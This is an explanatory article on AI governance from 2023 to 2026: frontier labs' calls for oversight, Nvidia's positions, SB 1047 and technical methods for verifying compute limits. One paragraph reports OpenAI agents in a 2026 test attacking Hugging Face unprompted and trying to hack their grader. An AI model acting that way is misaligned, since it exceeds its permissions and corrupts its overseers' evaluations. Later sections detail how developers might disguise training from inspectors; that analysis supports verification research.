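# AI lab researchers' calls for international safeguards and chip suppliers' resistance to new oversight, 2023 to 2026

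## The parties, the kinds of oversight and why chips matter

Frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, and in large numbers since July 2026, researchers and leaders at these companies have asked governments for technical safeguards and for international coordination on how fast AI develops. Nvidia, which sells more AI chips than any other company, accepts some safeguards but has argued against new laws and slowing AI development.

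A company can favour technical safeguards and still resist oversight. Technical safeguards are engineered measures that prevent, limit or detect harm from an AI system, such as restrictions on who may use it or monitors on what it does. Oversight means checks on a developer by someone outside the company, ranging from a voluntary audit to the legal power to block a model.

### From chip designer to frontier lab

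Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, including those of Nvidia's American rivals, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. TSMC depends in turn on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that etch the finest features onto silicon.

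The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. A shortage at any of these steps holds up the others. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and memory had probably taken its place by the end of 2025.

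Finished chips go into servers, which are housed in data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is one of the largest data centre operators. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia announced that AWS would install another 2 million Nvidia chips over about two years. Frontier labs such as Anthropic rent compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, from these operators. Engineers usually measure compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

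Money moves in the opposite direction. The lab pays the cloud operator, the operator pays Nvidia (or a server maker that has bought from Nvidia), and Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory companies. Some labs buy directly from Nvidia, whose *Segment Information*, part of its financial filings, lists AI model makers among both its direct and its indirect customers. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). By then Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, an increase it attributed mainly to multi-year memory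 contracts.

Several companies have more than one role in this chain. Google trains the Gemini models, designs chips called TPUs, mostly for its own data centres, and rents out computing through Google Cloud, which also buys from Nvidia. Google is therefore a lab, a supplier, and both a competitor and a customer of Nvidia. Amazon runs AWS and designs a chip called Trainium. Nvidia also trains models, and its *2026 Annual Report* lists six families of them. It also owns Hugging Face, the website from which developers download other people's models.

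"Labs against suppliers" therefore describes the leading public positions. There are exceptions on both sides, and both have money at stake.

### Kinds of oversight

Part of the case for oversight rests on a forecast of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in which years of progress take months or less, but it doesn't guarantee one. If one generation of AI takes twelve months to develop and each generation halves the time its successor needs, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and all later generations arrive within 24 months of the start. But if improvements become harder to find at the same rate as AI systems become faster at research, each generation still takes twelve months and there is no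 explosion. Limited chip supply could also slow progress, because experiments need compute and new factories take years to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models already produce most of the code at the major AI companies. Coding is only one part of research, and it is unclear how much of the rest will be automated.

The weakest form of oversight is a voluntary commitment, which nobody outside the company can enforce. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, according to Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Each company chooses its own threshold, and Miailhe complains that companies shift them as competition intensifies.

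Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 is one of several state transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Amodei says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Officials learn more this way, though often after the event, and they gain no authority over the model.

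In an outside audit, an independent party inspects a company's safeguards and reports what it finds. Miailhe wants experts with enough resources to verify that access controls, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work. Auditors normally visit at an agreed time and then leave, while embedded evaluators would be outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside the lab. Amodei has proposed them for the industry, and Miailhe thinks the idea is sound but too much for one company to take on alone. Continuing access matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model in use only inside a lab may have easier access to the lab's private code and data, including the files that make up the model itself.

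One kind of oversight is testing that the law requires before a model is released. Anthropic's legislative proposal, published alongside Amodei's essay, would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei bases the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. The tester could be a similar agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

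Unlike testing of this kind, a limit on pace restricts what a lab can train. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping development. One way is to cap the compute available for training, and Sastry and colleagues include a physical version among their policy options, which restricts the connections between chips. A large training run spreads its calculations over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so chips with restricted connections could not work together efficiently beyond a certain number. A limit that rival countries agree on also needs verification, a way for each to confirm that the other is keeping to it.

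The strongest measure is a government power to halt training, because it applies before a dangerous model exists. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, in which no party could start a risky training run alone. A regulator whose approval was required could stop the run by refusing. Amodei's proposal does not go this far, but he would have governments consider harsher measures if AI systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

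This ranking is rough because oversight can be strong either in how much an outsider can see or in whether they can block a decision. An embedded evaluator could know a model far better than any government tester and still have no power to hold it back.

Export controls are separate from this scale because they regulate chip sellers, not developers' conduct. They are government rules on which goods may go to which countries or buyers. They usually work through licences, so much depends on how officials treat applications. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for certain chips going to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Sellers still needed a licence, but they had a better chance of getting one.

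A rule that the bureau issued in November 2026 is a good example of this form. A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them by renting time on chips in another country. Lawyers call this remote access, and earlier rules had left its status unsettled (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 of them, a figure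 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to the news site TechCrunch. An American lab could train a model of any size at home without a licence under this rule.

### Why regulators turn to chips

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make an AI model. Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers including several OpenAI employees, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern and give four reasons.

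Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Chips are also easy to withhold, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwelcome user and two users cannot share the same processing time. Algorithms are harder to control because a published method costs almost nothing to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

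Chips can also be counted, and their speed and memory are listed in published specifications. A law can therefore set a compute threshold and apply only to models above it, as Anthropic's testing proposal does.

Finally, very few companies make the chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips at over 90%, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. Epoch AI, which also counts chips such as Google's TPUs, attributes to Nvidia more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Chip designers face some competition, but most rely on TSMC, which relies on ASML. Ownership of compute is also concentrated. By Miailhe's figures, the United States has about 75% of world capacity and China 15%, so an agreement between the two governments could cover about 90% of it.

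Models are much harder to control once training is over. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developers cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the models' safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (2026) reports that versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, are available on Hugging Face without safeguards, and that security researchers can use such versions to look for vulnerabilities. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so a regulator is unlikely to find every copy. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues want rules on the development of frontier models as well as on their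 use.

Controls on chips still have serious gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Controls also give their targets a reason to build their own supply. Huawei, cut off from TSMC, developed a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. But a lab that wants to train at the frontier needs a very large number of chips together, which is harder to arrange in secret than a smuggled shipment.

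Better algorithms pose a slower but probably harder problem. They let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, so a threshold that covers only the most powerful models today will miss equally powerful ones later unless somebody lowers it. Lowering it brings in more companies and smaller machines. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, but concede that some specialised models may be dangerous while needing very little compute.

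## 2023 and 2024: the first appeals for coordination and Nvidia's early support

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first widely signed request to slow AI development. Its signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

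The condition mattered because a lab that stopped alone would lose six months to its rivals. But the letter contains no method for checking that a lab had stopped, and it was unclear which models counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) refers to models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test. Outsiders could not have applied that test either, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the compute it used. The organisers said they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

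The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to set up regulators, track large pools of compute and make developers liable for harm. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute, and they said that point had come.

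Most of the well-known signatories worked outside the frontier labs. The Decoder lists academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, executives such as Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and only three researchers from DeepMind. Musk announced his own lab, xAI, that July. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no frontier lab announced a pause and no government imposed one.

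In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower development now but thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since that year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system reliably does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models offer researchers much more to learn from.

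The letter's signatories could answer that much of what they proposed did not depend on better models. Regulators, auditing rules and a register of large computing clusters take years to set up, and work on them could have started in 2023. Amodei now gives public deliberation as a reason for slowing down, and that reason applied then too. His objection is stronger against the technical research, because a pause would also have delayed the models he considers worth studying. Six months was probably too short for the institutional work. California's legislature took about that long to pass one AI safety bill in 2024, and the governor then vetoed it.

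In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the frontier labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, along with many of their researchers. The academics who signed included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statement probably attracted people who had stayed away from the pause letter because it contained no request, so a lab leader could sign it and keep training models. Lab employees first asked for slower development in large numbers in July 2026.

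### What Nvidia endorsed in September 2023

Nvidia first took a formal position on 12 September 2023, when it endorsed voluntary commitments that the White House had drawn up and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies had accepted in July. Nvidia said the commitments included testing AI products before deploying them and protecting models against hackers and insiders. The White House described the commitments as a way to keep AI safe until regulations were in place. They did not limit how fast a company could develop AI or how many chips it could buy.

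That afternoon Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had proposed that companies developing high-risk AI should need a licence and be overseen by an independent body. Dally accepted part of this. In his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), he compared AI with driving, flying and medicine, and wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". When he spoke to the senators, he said that such services "could" face these requirements "when necessary", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

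Dally told the senators that the rules should depend on a model's use, with strict rules for a system that chooses medical procedures but not for one that controls a building's temperature. He thought governments could regulate how people use and deploy models but would struggle to regulate how developers create them, because developers who met obstacles in the United States would go elsewhere and the parameters of even a very large model fit on a USB drive.

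Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified beside him and went further, supporting a licence for the most advanced models, whatever their use. He compared it to the rule that Boeing must have a new aircraft certified before United Airlines can fly it. Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run started and ended. He wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were, as banks do. Microsoft rents out computing power and buys Nvidia's chips, so suppliers already disagreed about oversight in 2023.

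Part of the disagreement was over how dangerous AI could become. Dally acknowledged that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and he wanted developers to make sure models were safe before releasing them. But he called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction". He argued that an AI model is a program that takes an input and produces an output, so it can only affect what people connect to that output, and that people can put a human in between for any critical use.

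This argument assumes that developers know everything a model can reach, but in July 2026 they did not. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. According to Amodei, the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, and the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. The agents did not seize power, which Dally had said would never happen, but they did far more than their developers intended.

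Dally also told the senators that no nation or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development. Other companies did make AI chips, as he pointed out, but Nvidia dominated the market. Dally's main worry was that if foreign customers could not buy American chips, they would buy others, software engineers would write their programs for those, and the United States would eventually lose its lead. Smith recognized the strength of this argument but said that preventing abuse of a company's technology was the best reason to lose business.

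Dally's position on international coordination was close to what lab researchers later requested. He wrote that safe AI would require cooperation on norms and regulations, which would be effective only "with the participation of every major power". This could be a reason either to seek a treaty or to reject national rules until one exists. Dally recommended working with other governments but did not propose an agreement.

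### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

Governments made their first attempt at such cooperation in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

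Scientists from China and the West also held their own meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio and Russell convened the first in England in October 2023, with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Most of the participants were academics with no power to commit a lab or a government, but their agreement shows that Chinese and Western experts could settle on a common list of dangers.

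On 20 May 2024, the day before the next summit opened in Seoul, 25 researchers published a consensus paper in the journal *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* describes them as leading academic experts and names Hinton, Yao and Russell among them. They asked governments to make rigorous risk assessments compulsory and to require developers to demonstrate that their systems could not cause harm. They proposed that some rules take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and even halt it. They called for much larger regulators, at a time when the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million a year, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

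Sixteen companies at Seoul instead made voluntary commitments to publish frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks. The UK government announced that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. This was a promise to stop, which the White House commitments had not included, but each company would decide for itself when its risks were too high.

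Wood (2024), in *Big tech pledges to undertake some AI Seoul-searching*, reported that the first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung, which supply cloud computing or memory chips. Nvidia joined only in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Its commitments cover the models it develops, not the chips it sells to others.

Fewer governments reached agreement in Seoul than at Bletchley. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on cooperation, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China sent officials and company representatives to Seoul but was not one of the ten.

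### SB 1047, the first test of a binding rule

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have turned several of these promises into law. The June 2024 version, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down before training it, and to assess its risks before using or releasing it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor.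 Fines could have reached 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

The bill also required companies that rent out compute to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model, assess whether the customer planned to do so, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the training down. These duties applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Building one would require roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 16-bit precision, so only the largest data centres would have qualified.

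OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Washington should regulate frontier AI and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Anthropic had asked for amendments in July, objecting to a new state agency and to penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. In August, legislators accepted some of its requests and made other changes to make the bill more acceptable to the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) describes the reaction that prompted the changes. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

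More than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs were less hesitant and publicly urged Newsom to sign the bill. Some of them worked at OpenAI, which opposed it. In June a smaller group, mostly from OpenAI, had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the Assembly committee quoted this passage at the start of its analysis.

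Nvidia does not appear to have taken a public position of its own. Google, which is both a lab and a cloud company, and Meta both wrote to legislators opposing the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Trade associations spoke for cloud companies in general. In *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that checks on customers would violate their privacy and drive them to cloud providers outside the United States. Smith had recommended much the same checks to the Senate a year earlier.

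The objection about liability reached furthest beyond the large companies. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call (2024) that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. The June version partly addressed this by making anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations the responsible developer. Below that level, the original developer still had to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm from modified copies, which is difficult for the developer of an open-weight model. The committee replied that the shutdown requirement, at least, covered only copies under the developer's control.

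More than 150 organisations and individuals took a position on the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The legislature still passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, calls an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

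Dally had made a similar case for regulating uses. That approach is reasonable for a medical chatbot, but it offers little protection against a model still inside the lab. But there is little sign that chip companies had much to do with the veto. The most prominent corporate opponents were OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which train models themselves.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency bill that left out the duties on cloud companies. Anthropic backed it, this time without a long negotiation, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, as it had opposed SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

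## How a limit on AI development could be verified

SB 1047 would have let California fine developers who broke the bill's rules, but governments have no such power over each other. If the United States and China agreed to limit the pace of AI development, each would need evidence of how the other was using its data centres, and each would want to reveal as little as possible about its own models.

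### Checking a declared training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, describes how inspectors could get this evidence by examining a random sample of chips. Shavit assumes that a developer might want to break the rules but would do so only if it expected to look compliant.

The process starts when a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions, briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory. It does this at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights beforehand. Each chip in a large run holds only part of the model, so each copy is a fragment. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy, and saves it where the developer cannot change it. Inspectors can later ask for the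 copy and check it against the hash to tell whether it is genuine.

The developer also has to declare its training runs and keep a transcript of each one, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors pick chips at random from a list of all those the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer must then say which declared run each hash came from. Training on the same data with the same settings gives nearly the same weights, so inspectors can test whether the transcript leads to the recorded fragment. If it does, they know how much compute and what data the run used, and can compare this with the rules.

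Testing a transcript against the recorded fragment is difficult. Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original and would probably not match it exactly. Developers would also refuse to hand over their data and weights, so the test has to work without inspectors seeing them. Shavit treats much of this as an open research problem. Later proposals rely on repeating only parts of a run.

To catch a forbidden training run, inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in it. Shavit estimates that they would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million AI chips worldwide, but Epoch AI has since counted about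 20 million, which would roughly double the work.

Many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme requires. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves this problem.

A random sample is only useful if the list of chips is complete. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and rules requiring cloud companies and developers to report how much compute they use for training. They also consider ways to monitor chip activity without exposing private data. They disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable, and they warn that monitoring could leak commercial and strategic secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it.

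*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from training to the large-scale use of finished models. Inspectors would have to establish that declared models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, that they meet the agreed rules, that known data centres have done no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these its rival checks least well, so even perfect checks on declared runs would achieve little if nobody looked for hidden data centres.

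Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to rule out undeclared work in a known data centre. Inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period. If the declared work accounts for 60% of the capacity, the developer would have to show that the other 40% stood idle.

The evidence could come from six largely independent sources. Chips could log their own activity. Devices outside the chips could intercept the data that passes between them, or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could use these three now, although it is unclear how often they would expose a violation. Chip logs would give the most detailed picture, but a government might have to trust chips that its rival had designed or tampered with. External devices partly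 avoid this problem, and engineers could fit some to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get round both chip logs and external devices until there is substantial progress on a long list of research problems.

### What inspectors would see of a large run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 5 × 10^25 operations, and a developer secretly plans one of 10^26. Its chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, but chips spend much of their time in training waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, each does 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. The developer could finish it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips.

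Those chips would draw about 29 megawatts, and the building would be hard to disguise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Sites of that size usually need cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are rare on buildings with such a small floor area. An automated classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Satellite images do not show what the chips are doing, however, and by a 2023 estimate the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

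Purchase records would help less. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20 million chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The 29,000 chips in this example would be about 3% of those.

Shavit's method would work well if the chips were on the inspectors' list. If each chip recorded its weights once every ten days on average, nearly all of the 29,000 would hold a fragment from the second half of the run, after it had passed the limit. If the developer owned 100,000 chips, inspecting seven at random would give about a 90% chance of finding one that had taken part. Inspectors who had to sample from all 20 million chips in the world would need to check about 1,600 for the same chance.

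A power meter on the building's supply line could add evidence from outside the developer's control. In large training runs, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle even when its timing drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. The disguise also meant that the model learned less from each operation, so in small experiments the developer needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. With that much extra compute, the run in this example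 would need about 56,000 to 106,000 chips to finish on time.

These figures come from simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a real chip, a single Nvidia H200 running a small model, during permitted work. Kimpson then built a monitor to flag anything different. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator had corrupted the original recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training and still appear to work normally, so inspectors would need to supervise those recordings closely. Neither experiment shows how well the methods would work on thousands of real chips together.

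Power is a much poorer guide to how many operations took place. The energy per operation depends on the number format and even on the values being multiplied, and the operator controls both. In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's theoretical capacity without raising its energy use above a plausible level. The 29,000 chips in the example have a theoretical capacity of 2.5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. If the same percentage applied to them, their owner could declare one run of 10^26 operations and hide a second of the same size. Under the strictest extra conditions, which include letting inspectors repeat the declared work, the hidden share fell to at most 5.9%, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations for the chips in the example.

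Chips in one building exchange their results over internal cables, so most network traffic is invisible from outside and inspectors would need devices inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a group of chips, so that inspectors can compare this raw evidence with the declared work. It does not address undeclared chips.

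A developer could also split the run between sites. Each of 29 sites with 1,000 chips would draw about one megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that data centres of this size tend to use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. There are at least 1,325 data centres that large, and perhaps as many as 30,000. The chips would still have to exchange results over slower long-distance links, which would slow training and leave traffic between the sites. Training methods that need less communication would reduce both effects.

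Splitting the run in other ways helps a cheater less. Using fewer chips for longer barely improves the odds of escaping Shavit's inspections, because inspectors get more chances to sample each chip. A developer might also declare several smaller runs, each below the limit and each starting from the previous run's weights. Inspectors could spot this because the transcripts have to include the starting weights for the run to be reproducible, but the agreement would need to count such runs together. Several companies could also contribute a few chips each. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one and sampling from their combined stock, which takes many more inspections.

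All these methods get weaker as the compute threshold falls. A US executive order temporarily required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above limits ranging from 10^27 operations down to 10^24. A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days. The chips would draw 0.3 megawatts and fit into three shipping containers. Better algorithms would force governments to keep lowering the threshold, so even an agreement that started with a high one would gradually come to cover runs too small to identify from satellites and power records.

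Tracking new chips from the factory is less prone to this weakness because so few companies make them. If inspectors followed every new chip to a monitored data centre, they would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement began.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the country where its owner says it is. It would support both chip registries and export controls. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and often cannot penetrate data centre walls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers measuring signal delay the most promising approach (*Location Verification for AI Chips*).

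*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that could work with existing chips. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. After a firmware update, the chip could answer messages from "landmark" servers at known, trusted locations near the main clusters of data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would periodically ask an exporter or user to run the check. The chip would sign its reply with its key, and the server would measure how long the reply took.

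Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply one millisecond later, the signals have covered at most 300 km, so the chip is within 150 km of the server. This distance is an upper limit, because any delay along the way makes the chip seem further from the server than it is. A chip in Beijing cannot reply to a server in Paris quickly enough to seem to be in Paris, because no signal can travel faster than light.

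Real connections add a lot of delay because light moves about a third more slowly in glass fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely follow a straight line, and equipment along the route takes time to pass messages on. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites an estimate of about five milliseconds for delays near the ends of a connection. Adding five milliseconds to a round trip would alone increase the circle's radius by 750 km.

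*D-GATE* (2023) measured round-trip times from a data centre in Paris. A reply from the data centre next door took 0.668 milliseconds, which puts it within about 100 km. A reply from Madrid, 1,052 km away, took 18.5 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel 2,775 km and back. That would still prove that the chip was not in China. A reply from Virginia took 76.6 milliseconds, which allows for a distance of almost 11,500 km. Beijing is well within that distance of Paris, so a server in Paris could not have ruled it out. The check therefore needs landmarks fairly close to the chips.

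Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside the circle around each one. In an experiment described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), this method accepted the true location and rejected 9 of 11 false ones around the world. The circles were too large to exclude the other two. One of the 169 landmarks that replied gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong, but comparison with the others exposed the error.

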